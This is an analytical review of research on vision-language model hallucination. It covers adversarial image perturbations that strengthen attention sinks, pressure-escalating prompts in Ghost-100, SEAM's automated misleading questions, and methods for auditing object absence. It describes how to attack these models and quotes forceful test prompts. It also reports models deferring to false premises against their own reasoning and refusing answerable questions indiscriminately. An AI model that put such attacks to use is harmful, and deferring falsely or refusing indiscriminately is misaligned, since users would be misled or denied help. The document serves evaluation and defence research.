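This evidence is a correlation. Late sentences are less closely tied to the image because the training examples were written that way, and sinks could simply mark the change of subject. *SAGE* (2026) examines the five tokens after each sink and also reports that sinks frequently precede hallucination errors, but this supports the link only if wrong words follow sinks more often than correct words do.

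### What the attack optimises

The attack has the model describe the image, finds the token in the description that looks most likely to become an attention sink, and adjusts the pixels to strengthen it. The adjustments are meant to make later tokens attend heavily to that token and to make its internal vector resemble the average of the input. The process then repeats with the new description.

The objective doesn't target a particular false sentence or broken grammar, which probably helps keep the answers fluent. GPT-4 rated the writing about as highly as before the attack, and most descriptions stayed about the same length. In one example, InstructBLIP described a dog catching a frisbee at a swimming pool. After the attack, it still described the dog and the frisbee but placed them in a stadium with a large audience.

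Computing the changes requires white-box access to a model, though not necessarily the one the attacker wants to mislead. The code is available through the *Mirage-in-the-Eyes* page on Hugging Face, but only on request and for research. Wang and colleagues keep the altered images confidential.

### Results on four open models

The paper lists six models, but only four are open: InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and Shikra. Each described pictures from HalluBench, a benchmark with detailed human annotations. GPT-4 judged each sentence against these annotations, without seeing the picture. The main measures are the shares of sentences and words that are hallucinated. Unlike CHAIR, they also cover wrong attributes and relations.

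The baseline is random noise of the same strength as the attack. The table shows the highest share of hallucinated sentences across three strengths, for each of three ways of choosing the next token. Greedy search takes the most probable token, beam search compares several candidate texts, and nucleus sampling picks at random among likely tokens.

| Decoding | Model | Original images | Random noise | Attack |
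|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | InstructBLIP | 62.9% | 63.3% | 68.4% |
| | LLaVA-1.5 | 59.6% | 59.1% | 65.1% |
| | MiniGPT-4 | 58.1% | 63.4% | 64.6% |
| | Shikra | 53.0% | 56.1% | 57.9% |
| Greedy search | InstructBLIP | 68.1% | 67.7% | 71.7% |
| | LLaVA-1.5 | 45.2% | 46.0% | 53.0% |
| | MiniGPT-4 | 54.4% | 56.7% | 59.4% |
| | Shikra | 45.7% | 47.9% | 56.0% |
| Nucleus sampling | InstructBLIP | 49.4% | 47.9% | 56.3% |
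| | LLaVA-1.5 | 48.0% | 49.9% | 55.7% |
| | MiniGPT-4 | 54.0% | 55.5% | 61.3% |
| | Shikra | 48.2% | 46.8% | 57.0% |

The attack beats random noise in all twelve rows, by 5.5 percentage points on average, so the optimisation has an effect. The size of the effect in any single row is uncertain because Wang and colleagues give no margins of error, and random noise alone moved the rate by as much as five points in either direction. The effect is also small compared with that of an ordinary software setting. Switching LLaVA-1.5 from beam search to greedy search lowered its rate on unaltered images by 14 points.

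The high hallucination rates on the original images are partly due to the grader. If the annotations omit a chair, GPT-4 may count a correct mention of it as a hallucination. Two human experts checked four sets of descriptions and found fewer hallucinations in each than GPT-4 did. For LLaVA-1.5 with greedy search, the attack raised the rate from 42.4% to 47.6% by the experts' count and from 45.2% to 53.0% by GPT-4's. The increase the experts found was about a third smaller.

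Wang and colleagues also tested short answers on OK-VQA, whose questions require outside knowledge. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell from 60.0% to as low as 52.3% on images made for it. But accuracy rose in eight of the 48 combinations of models and strengths. Also, a wrong answer to a knowledge question isn't necessarily a hallucination about the picture.

### Other models as receivers

Images made for one open model also affected the other three. With beam search, the share of hallucinated sentences rose by an average of 4.0 percentage points across the twelve pairs of source and receiving models. The paper's headline figure of 10.9 points comes from one pair, in which Shikra described images made for LLaVA-1.5. Both figures are changes in an average, so they can't be converted into a transfer rate, which counts individual images.

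Wang and colleagues note that the attack transfers better between models with the same type of vision encoder. The average rise was 6.4 points between models that share an encoder type and 2.8 points between those that don't, and the other two decoding methods show a similar gap. All four language models are versions of LLaMA or its offshoot Vicuna, so the encoder is the more obvious difference between the models. Much of the effect may therefore depend on how the encoder responds to the altered pixels, whatever happens to attention later.

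The two commercial models were GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the smaller versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. The share of hallucinated words rose by 3.4 points for one and 5.3 for the other. Human experts found that the commercial models got attributes and relations wrong more often, while the open models invented things more often. Wang and colleagues report no random-noise baseline for either commercial model, and noise alone raised the share of hallucinated words by up to 5.3 points in the open models. The increases are therefore weak evidence that the attack works even on these two models, which OpenAI and Google have since replaced.

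### Existing defences

Wang and colleagues then tried the attack on models that used methods for reducing hallucination. The table again shows the highest rate of hallucinated sentences across the three attack strengths.

| Tested model | Defence | How it works | Original images | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | none (beam search) | | 59.6% | 65.1% |
| | OPERA | penalises sinks while the model writes | 50.3% | 55.9% |
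| | VCD | adjusts token probabilities using a distorted image | 51.4% | 62.4% |
| | Less is More | trains the model to stop sooner | 43.7% | 52.8% |
| MiniGPT-4 | none (beam search) | | 58.1% | 64.6% |
| | OPERA | as above | 43.7% | 60.8% |
| | LRV-Instruction | trains on examples with false premises | 67.2% | 71.4% |
| | LURE | has a second model revise the answer | 48.6% | 60.0% |

"Mirage in the Eyes" concludes that the attack broke every defence and brought hallucination back to its undefended level. This overstates the result for LLaVA-1.5. With OPERA or Less is More, its hallucination rate under attack stayed below its rate on original images with no defence. The comparison is rough because the defences ran with their own default settings. LRV-Instruction offered little protection for the attack to remove, since MiniGPT-4 hallucinated more with it than without it.

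OPERA's failure on MiniGPT-4 is the most striking because OPERA is designed to suppress sinks. Wang and colleagues suggest that it handles only naturally occurring sinks. But even the weakest perturbation raised the rate from 43.7% to 57.1%, so OPERA's benefit for this model may be fragile. A test with random noise could have shown which explanation is right.

Another defence ends the answer just before the first sink. On original images, it cut InstructBLIP's share of hallucinated words from 77.3% to 52.6%, but it also made the descriptions less than half as long. With the same defence, perturbed images raised the share to 70.0%. If the detector caught the sinks, the remaining text contained none, so the perturbation must cause some errors in another way, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's own explanation.

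### Do studies of sinks agree on the cause?

Work on reducing hallucination offers conflicting advice about sinks. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined sinks among the image tokens. Blocking the answer's access to these sinks hardly changed performance, while blocking the same number of random image tokens caused a marked drop. They concluded that attention to these sinks is wasted, so they moved part of it to other image tokens, but only in attention heads that already focused on the image. When they did this in every head, the model could not answer.

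The benefit was small. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, the per-caption CHAIR score fell from 45.0% to 43.2%, and accuracy on POPE rose from 84.8% to 85.9%. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the CHAIR score fell by only 0.4 points.

Zhang, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Focus, Deep Fixes*, recommend the opposite. They found that the model hallucinated less when its first layers had many image sinks, so they copied the attention pattern of the head with the most sinks to all other heads in its layer. In *Seeing Clearly by Layer Two* (2024), an earlier preprint on the same idea, this lowered LLaVA-1.5's per-caption CHAIR score from 47.0% to 36.4%, but its F1 on POPE stayed at 85.7.

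Part of this conflict comes from the preprint's definition of a sink, which is an image token whose average attention weight exceeds 0.0015 or 0.002, depending on the experiment. LLaVA-1.5 has 576 image tokens, and an even split would give each a weight of about 0.0017. So "many sinks" here means that attention is spread over much of the picture, which is close to what Kang and colleagues were trying to achieve.

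*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) uses a far higher threshold, 100 times the even share. Seven of its ten newer models had substantial sinks by this measure. In the four of these that use full attention throughout, removing the image sinks sent the attention back to the sink in the text, and accuracy changed by at most three points. Forcing the freed attention onto the image instead gave the object in question up to 2.6 times as much attention but didn't improve accuracy. In the Gemma-4 models, however, the image sinks carried ordinary values and did affect the output.

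These results count against image sinks as a general cause of errors. They don't refute Wang and colleagues, whose sinks are in the answer rather than the image. The test also used questions about small details, not long descriptions. Other studies from 2026 still favour a version of the attention explanation. *Look Clearly Before Answering* (2026) reports that heads dominated by sinks retain information about the image, but that the sinks outweigh it. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, lists both redistributing sinks and preserving them as remedies.

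The two lines of work therefore agree only on the general idea that models err when relevant parts of the image have too little influence. Wang and colleagues compare their attack only with random noise. A more direct test of why it works would compare it with an equally strong perturbation optimised for something unrelated to attention sinks.

### What a red team learns from each kind of image

Developers whose products accept uploaded pictures have reason to test perturbations. An attacker could post an image that leads the model to a false description but looks harmless to a person checking it. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) demonstrates a more specific attack, in which a small perturbation makes a model describe a military tank as an ambulance. That attack works through the vision encoder's embedding rather than through attention sinks. These are worst-case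 results, and a low error rate on ordinary photographs doesn't show that a model can resist such attacks.

Natural-looking images are more useful than perturbed ones for finding everyday errors. If a model reports a leopard in photographs of beads, a developer can collect more such photographs and estimate how often customers will see this error. A perturbed image doesn't help the developer find similar cases, because nothing visible in the swimming pool picture explains why the model reported a stadium.

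Perturbations also don't always change the answer. *Corrupted but Correct* (2026) points out that a perturbation has to survive the vision encoder, then the network that connects the encoder to the language model, and then the language model. The paper examines models' internals to find the stage where attacks fail. A red team that records only the final answer could miss damage that a slightly different question would expose.

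Xu, Luo and Liu (2026) report better results under several kinds of attack with *PDA*, a newer defence that leaves the model unchanged but rephrases the question, splits it into parts and combines the answers. Other newer defences retrain the encoder, as *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) does for CLIP. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), encoders trained to withstand perturbations also improved scores on POPE. Worst-case and everyday errors may therefore share some causes, although POPE is a narrow test of everyday errors.

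## Keeping the image fixed and changing the question: Ghost-100 and SEAM

A question can cause an error on its own. Asking "What brand is the knife?" can lead a model to describe a knife even if the picture shows only a banana. Researchers test how much of an error comes from the question by keeping the image fixed and changing the question.

### One image, several questions

Seth, Manocha and Agarwal (2024) give an example in *Towards a Systematic Evaluation of Hallucinations in Large-Vision Language Models*. LLaVA-1.5 correctly answered that a picture contained no person, but when asked where the person was, it described someone standing near a yellow car.

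Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, asked four questions about each of some 3,000 COCO photographs. Three are about whether the photograph contains a particular object: one that is there, an absent one picked at random, and an absent one that would fit the scene. For a baseball game, these are a bat, a statue and a baseball cap. The fourth is a false-premise question, like those in HaloQuest, such as what logo is on the batter's cap. The right response is that there is no cap. The table shows the share of correct responses.

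| Model | Present object | Random absent object | Plausible absent object | False premise about the plausible object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6% | 94.1% | 64.9% | 41.6% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 97.5% | 85.6% | 61.2% | 29.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5% | 97.9% | 86.8% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0% | 97.2% | 81.5% | 64.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8% | 91.1% | 54.6% | 6.3% |

The models score 23 points lower on average when the object is plausible instead of random, and another 30 points lower when the question takes that object for granted. The second figure probably overstates the effect of the premise, because a model that guesses gets half of the yes/no questions right, but it has to correct the user unprompted to get credit when the question assumes the object.

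Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PVFH-Bench*, compared absent objects that look like something in the picture with absent objects that don't. (This group is separate from the Wangs behind HaloQuest and "Mirage in the Eyes".) One of their 258 COCO photographs shows a newspaper, and the look-alike is a magazine. Across ten models, five of which they also tested with reasoning switched on, accuracy on plain questions averaged 97.4% for the real object and 77.8% for the look-alike. Accuracy averaged 72.8% when a question wrongly assumed that some other absent object was present, and 43.5% when the assumed object was the look-alike.

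The false premise therefore lowered accuracy by 34 points for the same look-alike, and the resemblance lowered it by 29 points for the same type of question. The two effects also seem to reinforce each other. If they were independent, and models never failed on plain questions about other absent objects, accuracy on the hardest questions would be about 0.778 × 0.728 = 57%, not 43.5%. People checked a sample of the labels and found that 113 of 114 look-alikes were absent, so labelling errors can't explain much of the drop.

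### Ghost-100 and its image audit

Ghost-100 is a set of generated images in which the thing a question asks for is deliberately missing or unreadable. The tone of the question varies. Ghost-100 is unrelated to GHOST, and the tested models do not influence how its images look. *Tone Matters* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presented 600 images in January. *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) extended the set to 800 in April, with 100 in each of eight categories.

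In three categories, the name on a badge is blurred, replaced by meaningless characters or left blank. Three more show clocks and displays with no readable time, such as a clock without hands. Images in the two categories added in April lack an object that the viewer would expect from the setting or from what a person is doing, such as a microphone for a speaker at a podium.

A program assembled a prompt for each image and recorded the correct answer along with it. That answer is right only if the image generator followed the prompt, so Jiang and colleagues added an audit. GPT-4o-mini answered two yes/no questions about each image, and the image passed only if it met both conditions. In missing-object images, the object had to be absent and the scene had to contain enough hints to make its absence noticeable. For badges, a list of permitted words such as "POLICE" kept GPT-4o-mini from mistaking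 other text for a name.

The audit passed 717 of the 800 images, or 89.6%. Pass rates were lowest for digital displays (79%) and for scenes in which a person's actions suggest the object (78%). But the main results include all 800 images. Some of the 83 failures may be harmless, since an image with too few hints also fails, but others may show what is supposed to be missing.

In one printed example, the target is a pair of earbuds, and at all five levels of pressure the model reported an earbud in a woman's ear, usually along with a case in her hand. The scoring counts this as a hallucination, but the model may have answered so consistently because the generator drew the earbuds. GPT-4o-mini is itself a multimodal model that can make such mistakes, and Jiang and colleagues report no human check of its verdicts.

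### Five levels of pressure

The mildest question about a badge asks for a "Yes or No" answer on whether the name is clearly visible. Level 2 politely asks the model to try to transcribe the name, and level 3 tells it to do so "accurately". At level 4 the model is "required" to provide the name, and at level 5 it must do so immediately, "without refusal, explanation, or deviation".

In January, Hong and colleagues gave all five versions to three open models and collected 3,000 answers from each. Human annotators counted an answer as hallucinated if it gave a specific name or time. GPT-4o-mini, which was not given the image, also rated the severity of each answer from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (an elaborate invention).

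Every model's hallucination rate jumped between levels 1 and 2 but didn't keep rising. It fell for Qwen3-VL-8B between levels 2 and 3, for Qwen2-VL-7B between levels 3 and 4, and for MiniCPM-V 2.6 at level 5. Hong and colleagues suggest that forceful language triggers refusals learned in safety training. That could explain the result for MiniCPM-V, but Qwen3-VL's rate fell when "please attempt to" became "accurately", which isn't hostile and may have made the model more careful. In one printed refusal at level 5, the model cited privacy when declining to give the name on a badge. The refusal counts as correct, although it doesn't show that the model noticed the name was unreadable.

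The jump from level 1 to level 2 isn't clear evidence about tone either, because the task also changes. At level 1 the model has to say whether something is legible, while at the other levels it has to give the text itself. Only comparisons among levels 2 to 5 isolate the effect of tone.

In April, Jiang and colleagues tested nine open models, using fixed rules instead of annotators to count hallucinations. More pressure usually meant more hallucinations, but the pattern differed between models. From pressure level 1 to level 5, the hallucination rate rose from 23.1% to 41.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 21.4% to 37.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 38.6% to 63.8% for DeepSeek-VL-7B. The rate for InternVL2.5-8B stayed between 14.1% and 14.6% at every level. For Gemma-4-E4B, it rose from 1.5% to 13.5% at level 3, then fell to 0.1% at level 5.

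The exact values are uncertain because the paper contradicts itself. It gives InternVL2.5-8B's average rate as 14.40% in a table and 3.42% in the text. For Gemma-4-E4B, the table gives an average of 2.05%, but the three rates above imply an average of at least 3.0% over the five levels.

The questions about missing objects can also count uncertainty as hallucination. Level 4 tells the model to treat reflections and fragments as possible evidence and to lean towards "PRESENT" when uncertain. Level 5 requires "PRESENT" unless the model is completely certain that the object is absent. A model that follows these instructions may answer "PRESENT" only because it is unsure.

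Ghost-100 also can't distinguish a careful model from one that refuses everything, because it contains no legible badges or working clocks. Gemma-4-E4B's rate of 0.1% could therefore reflect careful reading or a habit of declining when a user is pushy. *VisionTrap* (2025) found such indiscriminate refusal in LLaVA, which in one test correctly called 96.7% of unanswerable questions unanswerable but said the same of 97.2% of the answerable ones.

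### How SEAM writes its questions

Ghost-100 puts the same five levels of pressure on every model. SEAM, by contrast, adapts its questions to the tested model, much as GHOST adapts its images. Zhang, Wo and colleagues (2026), in *SEAM*, took existing images from eleven public datasets and had language models write the questions. (They are a different group from the Zhangs who studied attention sinks.)

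SEAM combines a kind of error to look for, a way to provoke it and a question format. Zhang and colleagues call the ten kinds of error "skills". Each skill has a fixed definition and rules for choosing a target in the picture and writing the question. The table lists each skill with the share of test images on which SEAM found a valid hallucination, averaged over four models.

| Skill | What the model does wrong | Average | Range across models |
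|---|---|---|---|
| Object insertion | reports an absent object | 25.4% | 10.8–40.0% |
| Attribute shift | gets a colour, shape, material or size wrong | 12.9% | 1.7–39.2% |
| Perceptual relation | misreads position or contact | 7.5% | 0.8–15.0% |
| Counting error | miscounts objects | 61.0% | 50.0–71.7% |
| Text error | misreads text, digits or signs | 20.2% | 2.5–43.3% |
| Cognitive relation | misreads causes, actions or social relations | 15.0% | 8.3–23.3% |
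| Factual conflict | makes false factual claims about what is visible | 13.3% | 4.2–25.0% |
| Commonsense | contradicts physics, biology or causality | 12.3% | 10.0–13.3% |
| Reasoning overreach | asserts intentions or future events without support | 73.5% | 49.2–93.3% |
| Unverifiable inference | asserts details that are too blurred to make out | 35.4% | 18.3–59.2% |

SEAM provokes errors by hinting at something that would be typical of the scene, building a false claim into the question, or attributing an unsupported claim to a credible source. Its question formats range from true/false to open-ended.

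A question then goes through four steps:

1. A language model examines the image for details relevant to the skill, then writes a question and a reference answer.
2. A second model, the verifier, checks that the question fits the chosen skill, provocation and format, and that the reference answer is correct. It also rates whether the question sounds natural and whether a wrong answer would reveal the intended error.
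3. If the question passes, the tested model answers it. A third model, the judge, rates the answer from 1 to 10, and a score of 3 or less is a confirmed hallucination.
4. If the question failed the check or didn't produce a hallucination, SEAM revises it once, using the verifier's objections or the tested model's answer.

In one example, a tennis player is wearing black shoes. The tested model correctly answers that they are black and rejects a claim that they are white. SEAM uses these two failed attempts to write a new question with a stronger misleading premise that mentions white socks, and the model then answers that the shoes are white.

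This revision helps with only one image, so SEAM also updates each skill's rules to improve questions about other images. It runs on 400 images and sorts the attempts into invalid questions, valid questions that the tested model answered well, and valid questions that produced a hallucination. A language model reads these records and proposes changes to the rules. In one case, the original rules led to a question about an absent beach chair, which the tested model rejected. The updated rules led to a question about an absent kiteboard in a picture with a kite, and the tested model reported the kiteboard as present.

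SEAM keeps an update only if, on validation images, the share of valid questions doesn't fall and the discovery rate rises by at least 2.5 percentage points. Each skill has 40 validation images, so if the comparison uses only those, one additional hallucination is enough to produce the required rise. This may be why some accepted updates didn't help later. For GPT-5.2, the discovery rate for object insertion fell from 40.8% to 37.5% on the test images after an update.

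### How much SEAM finds

Zhang and colleagues tested SEAM on GPT-5.2, Kimi-K2.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with 1,200 images per model. Their main measure, the valid hallucination discovery rate, is the share of all images for which SEAM produced a valid question and a confirmed hallucination.

| Version of SEAM | Valid questions | Discovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no feedback or rule updates | 74.7% | 14.90% |
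| Up to two attempts with feedback | 97.9% | 24.33% |
| The same, with updated rules | 98.8% | 27.67% |

The 14.90% comes from a reduced version of SEAM, not from an existing benchmark. Much of the improvement comes from repairing bad questions. Among valid questions, the rate rose from 20.0% to 24.8% with feedback and to 28.0% with the updated rules. If feedback had only repaired questions and left the 20.0% unchanged, the discovery rate would still have risen to about 19.5%, a gain half as large as the actual gain from feedback.

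The average also hides large differences between skills. Counting and reasoning overreach account for almost half of the hallucinations found. Only object insertion corresponds to the false-positive hallucinations that DASH and GHOST look for.

Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of SEAM and repeated the test on 300 images. With GPT-5.2, just asking a language model for a difficult question gave a discovery rate of 3.3%. Adding the library of skills, provocations and formats raised it to 11.7%, and adding the image analysis raised it to 15.0%. Two independent attempts reached 17.3%, while two attempts with feedback reached 28.7%, so the feedback helped more than the extra attempt. The full system reached 32.7%. The versions ranked in the same order with Kimi-K2.5, with rates from 2.7% to 23.7%.

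The SEAM paper compared SEAM's questions with those from three benchmarks, POPE, AMBER and PhD. For each benchmark question, SEAM wrote one about the same image and type of error, and each question got one try. SEAM's discovery rate was higher in all twelve combinations of benchmark and model, and its average was 89.2% higher in relative terms. The largest difference was on POPE images with GPT-5.2, where the rate was 11.0% for POPE's questions and 38.0% for SEAM's.

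This comparison doesn't show whether SEAM finds weaknesses that the benchmarks miss or whether its questions are just more misleading. POPE's questions are neutral, while SEAM's contain hints, false claims or invented authorities. The ablations don't separate these two explanations, because they add the provocations together with the skills and formats. The most useful missing test would be to run SEAM with only neutral questions.

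The discovery rate also depends on which model writes the questions. When testing GPT-5.2 on 100 images, SEAM found hallucinations for 28% of them with questions from Qwen3.6-Plus, 43% with Claude Opus 5.5 and 21% with the small Qwen3.5-4B.

The human audits support the automatic grading, at least for GPT-5.2. Two annotators reviewed 900 questions and agreed with the verifier on 94.0%. Of the questions it had approved, 95.1% were valid. Zhang and colleagues also checked 817 answers by hand. The judge had found 97.8% of the hallucinations, and 97.4% of the answers it had flagged were hallucinations.

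### Does a misleading question test sight or deference?

One can object that a misleading question measures how readily a model defers to the user rather than how well it reads the picture. In the tennis example, the model had already named the right colour, so its later mistake doesn't show that it can't see the shoes.

PVFH-Bench provides evidence for this objection. In more than two thirds of the cases where a reasoning model accepted a false premise about a look-alike, the same model had correctly said the object was absent when asked directly. Qwen3.5-Plus wrote in its reasoning that it was confident there was no licence plate but had to answer the question, then said that the plate was to the right of the street sign. Reasoning made such errors more common. In the five models that Wang and colleagues tested with and without reasoning, it lowered accuracy on these false-premise questions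 from 60.9% to 40.2%.

A training experiment by Khayatan and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained Qwen2-VL-7B to prefer answers that fit the image, and its rate of rejecting false premises rose from 58.0% to 80.4%. Its accuracy on plain questions about plausible absent objects fell slightly, from 85.3% to 83.3%. The training made the model more likely to challenge the user but no better at recognizing what was missing. It also made the model too quick to reject premises, and on a separate test its accuracy on questions with true premises fell from 88.0% to 75.3%.

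But deference doesn't explain every error. In most of the PVFH-Bench cases where a premise changed a correct answer, the model took the real object as evidence for the absent one, for example by treating the newspaper as a magazine. Models also hallucinate without being misled. *To See or To Please* (Hong and Quan, 2026) replaced pictures with plain black images and asked ordinary questions about them. Pixtral-12B made up an answer in 72% of cases, while two Qwen3-VL models declined to answer in 93% to 98%.

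A model's written reasoning can help separate the two causes. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) proposes several signs of deference, including reaching the correct answer from the image and then switching to the user's wrong answer without citing new visual evidence. The licence plate example nearly fits this pattern, although the user implied something false rather than stating it. The magazine example is less clear, because the model's reasoning was uncertain from the start about what the image showed.

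The usual reply to the objection is that people do ask questions that don't fit their pictures. Blind people use the VizWiz app to photograph something and ask about it. According to *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021), 28% of the questions in the resulting dataset have no answer in the image. In *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (2024), the share was 38% of 600 VizWiz questions. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (2018) lists poor image quality and fingers in front of the camera among the reasons.

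This reply justifies some of the tests better than others. A blurred badge in Ghost-100 is close to what a VizWiz user might photograph, and somebody who can't see the picture may well ask about an object that isn't there. The VizWiz figures don't show that users invent authorities, as SEAM does, or that they forbid a model to refuse. Whether the model misread the image or deferred to the question makes no difference to a person who relies on the answer, but a developer needs to know which it was because better vision won't fix deference.

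### Choosing questions for generated images

A question used to test an image shouldn't introduce the error itself. GHOST's yes/no questions meet this condition because none of them assumes that the object is there.

Even neutral questions can give very different results depending on their wording, as they did for PaliGemma in the DASH experiments. *VOPE* (2025) reports that models answered "No" more often when asked whether an object was "physically depicted" than when asked whether it was in the image, although some models changed far less than others.

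An average over several wordings can therefore hide large differences between them, and it doesn't show whether they work on the same images. Suppose one wording misleads the model on 60 of 100 images and another on 30. The average is 45%, but anywhere from 0 to 30 images could mislead it with both. Researchers should report the success rate for each wording and the share of images that work with all of them.

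Leading questions can still be useful if researchers also ask them about the original photographs. If a leading question makes the model report a knife in 40 of 100 originals and 55 of 100 altered versions, the alterations account for only 15 points of the 55% success rate.

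## How to tell whether the object is really absent

Even when the question is neutral, a "Yes" is a hallucination only if the target object is absent from the image. If the check misses a small knife beside the banana, the model's correct "Yes" is counted as a hallucination. The opposite error, rejecting an image that has no knife, loses a real hallucination but doesn't add a false one.

The easiest check relies on a known edit. When AutoHallusion removes an object from an image, for example, the edit supplies the correct answer. This check misses anything the edit didn't change, such as a second glass elsewhere in a café scene. It also doesn't work for GHOST, which redraws the whole image, or for DASH, which retrieves images whose contents aren't known in advance. With both methods, a person or a model has to examine the image.

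### One object detector

DASH rejects an image if the detector OWLv2 has a confidence above 0.1 that the object is there. To check how many accepted images still contain the object, Augustin and colleagues labelled ten random images from DASH-OPT's search with PaliGemma for each of their 380 objects. The object was visible in 5.2% of the images and clearly absent in 87.0%, and the remaining 7.8% were ambiguous.

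The 5.2% is an average over objects, because every object contributed ten images. The share among all 221,700 images from that search could be higher or lower, since the ptarmigan, with 5,079 images, counted the same as an object with 50. The difference could be large because the misses were concentrated in a few categories and most objects had none. OWLv2 overlooked pots and taps in plain view, very small mountain bikes, plush mice and coloured eggs. It also didn't treat vans or trucks as cars, so someone who tests a model only on cars can't assume an error rate of 5.2%.

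Augustin and colleagues accept that the low threshold discards some images that do cause hallucinations, though they warn that this could become a limitation with the most advanced models. The threshold probably also affects which errors DASH finds, because a detector is likely to have some confidence that a blade-shaped stem is a knife, so a threshold of 0.1 would tend to discard errors caused by resemblance. GHOST's threshold of 0.5 keeps more of these errors, but also more images that contain real knives.

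Most evidence on how detectors handle generated pictures comes from tests that check whether an image generator's picture shows what the prompt asked for. *GenEval* (2023), a test of this kind that uses a detector, agreed with people on 91% of 860 examples. But these were only the examples on which all five annotators agreed, so the figure leaves out the doubtful pictures that matter most for GHOST.

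Two recent papers report that GenEval's detector overlooks objects. *DynEval* (2026) shows it missing clearly visible objects in both real and generated images. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 judged that a picture generated from the prompt "a photo of a backpack" was correct, although GenEval had marked it as a failure. Both papers benefit from finding fault with GenEval, since *DynEval* promotes a rival test and *EPIC* presents a generation method that scored below two competitors on GenEval. They also rely on selected cases, and GenEval's detector isn't OWLv2. Still, when a detector overlooks an object, a model's correct "Yes" looks like a hallucination. Nobody seems to have measured how often OWLv2 overlooks objects that a search like GHOST's adds to images by accident.

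Running a detector takes little compute. *NegT2IBench* (2026), which tests whether image generators obey prompts containing negations, uses one that takes 0.78 seconds per image and 6.3 GiB of graphics memory.

### Four detectors

Yazdan Parast and colleagues repeated part of the GHOST experiment with a stricter filter. They added three detectors to OWLv2 and discarded an image if any of the four detected the object with a confidence of at least 0.5. When they tested Qwen2.5-VL, GHOST still succeeded with 322 of 1,419 photographs, or 22.7%. The table compares this with the main experiment's results for the same five objects.

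| Object | OWLv2 alone | Four detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Boat | 28.2% (258 of 915) | 16.1% (45 of 279) |
| Bottle | 43.5% (383 of 881) | 25.1% (68 of 271) |
| Clock | 18.2% (175 of 962) | 15.2% (44 of 290) |
| Suitcase | 38.7% (367 of 949) | 28.9% (81 of 280) |
| Traffic light | 31.5% (312 of 992) | 28.1% (84 of 299) |
| All five | 31.8% (1,495 of 4,699) | 22.7% (322 of 1,419) |

The paper presents the 22.7% as a sign that GHOST doesn't depend on one detector. Many successes do survive a stricter filter, but the rate fell by nine percentage points. The large fall for bottles supports the suspicion that OWLv2 often overlooks them, although the second experiment used fewer photographs and some of the differences may be due to chance.

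Adding detectors also adds false alarms. Suppose each of the four wrongly reports the object in 5% of images without it, and these errors are independent. Together they would reject 1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5% of those images. The true success rate could therefore be above 22.7%. It could also be lower, since all four detectors might miss the same oddly drawn bottle.

The extra computation is modest, so the main drawback is the lost finds. The choice of detectors also limits which objects can be tested. YOLOv8, one of the three added detectors, recognises only a fixed list of categories, so it would be of little use for a target such as Baumkuchen.

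### Votes from 40 people

Yazdan Parast and colleagues also asked 40 people whether the target object was in the image, allowing only "Yes" or "No" as answers. They sampled 50 successful images per object for each of Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-v1.6, or 500 per model. The participants also saw control images, which unCLIP had generated from photographs of the object.

| Images | Votes | "Yes" votes |
|---|---|---|
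| GHOST, made for Qwen2.5-VL | 1,607 | 13.7% |
| GHOST, made for LLaVA-v1.6 | 1,590 | 11.0% |
| Controls that contain the object | 1,056 | 91.2% |

The paper concludes that the images don't contain the object, but 13.7% is enough to change the main result. If that share of the 2,816 successes for Qwen2.5-VL contained the object, about 386 would be false successes, and the rate across the 9,423 photographs would fall from the reported 29.9% to 25.8%. The same correction would lower LLaVA-v1.6's rate from 28.1% to 25.0%.

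This calculation treats the share of "Yes" votes as the share of images that contain the object, but the two may differ. Each image got about three votes. If voters always agreed, 13.7% of the images got only "Yes" votes. But if no image got more than one "Yes", about 41% of them got one, and the majority voted "No" on every image. The paper reports only the combined votes, so it's impossible to tell which case is closer to the truth.

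Voters also make mistakes. Let x be the share of images that contain the object, h the share of "Yes" votes when it is there, and f the share when it isn't. The overall share of "Yes" votes is then

v = x · h + (1 − x) · f

which gives

x = (v − f) / (h − f)

For Qwen2.5-VL's images, v is 0.137, and the controls suggest that h is 0.912. But all the controls contained the object, so the study didn't measure f. The table shows how much the result depends on f.

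| Assumed "Yes" votes when the object is absent (f) | Images that contain the object (x) | Corrected success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15.0% | 25.4% |
| 5% | 10.1% | 26.9% |
| 10% | 4.6% | 28.5% |
| 13.7% | 0.0% | 29.9% |

The value of h is also uncertain, because the controls were meant to show the object clearly, while a knife that GHOST generates by accident may be small or malformed. If voters noticed only 70% of such knives and never reported one that wasn't there, 19.6% of the images would contain a knife, and the success rate would be 24.0%.

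Control images without the object would have narrowed this range. The best controls would be photographs regenerated with their original embeddings, because they look as artificial as GHOST's images but contain no deliberate cue. GHOST's main experiment also lacks this control.

Yazdan Parast and colleagues report that 86% to 89% of the votes on GHOST's images were "No", and compare this with the 87% of DASH images that were clearly free of the object. But DASH's labellers could call an image ambiguous, an option GHOST's voters didn't have. An unsure voter who chose "No" therefore raised GHOST's figure, whereas an unsure labeller who chose "ambiguous" lowered DASH's.

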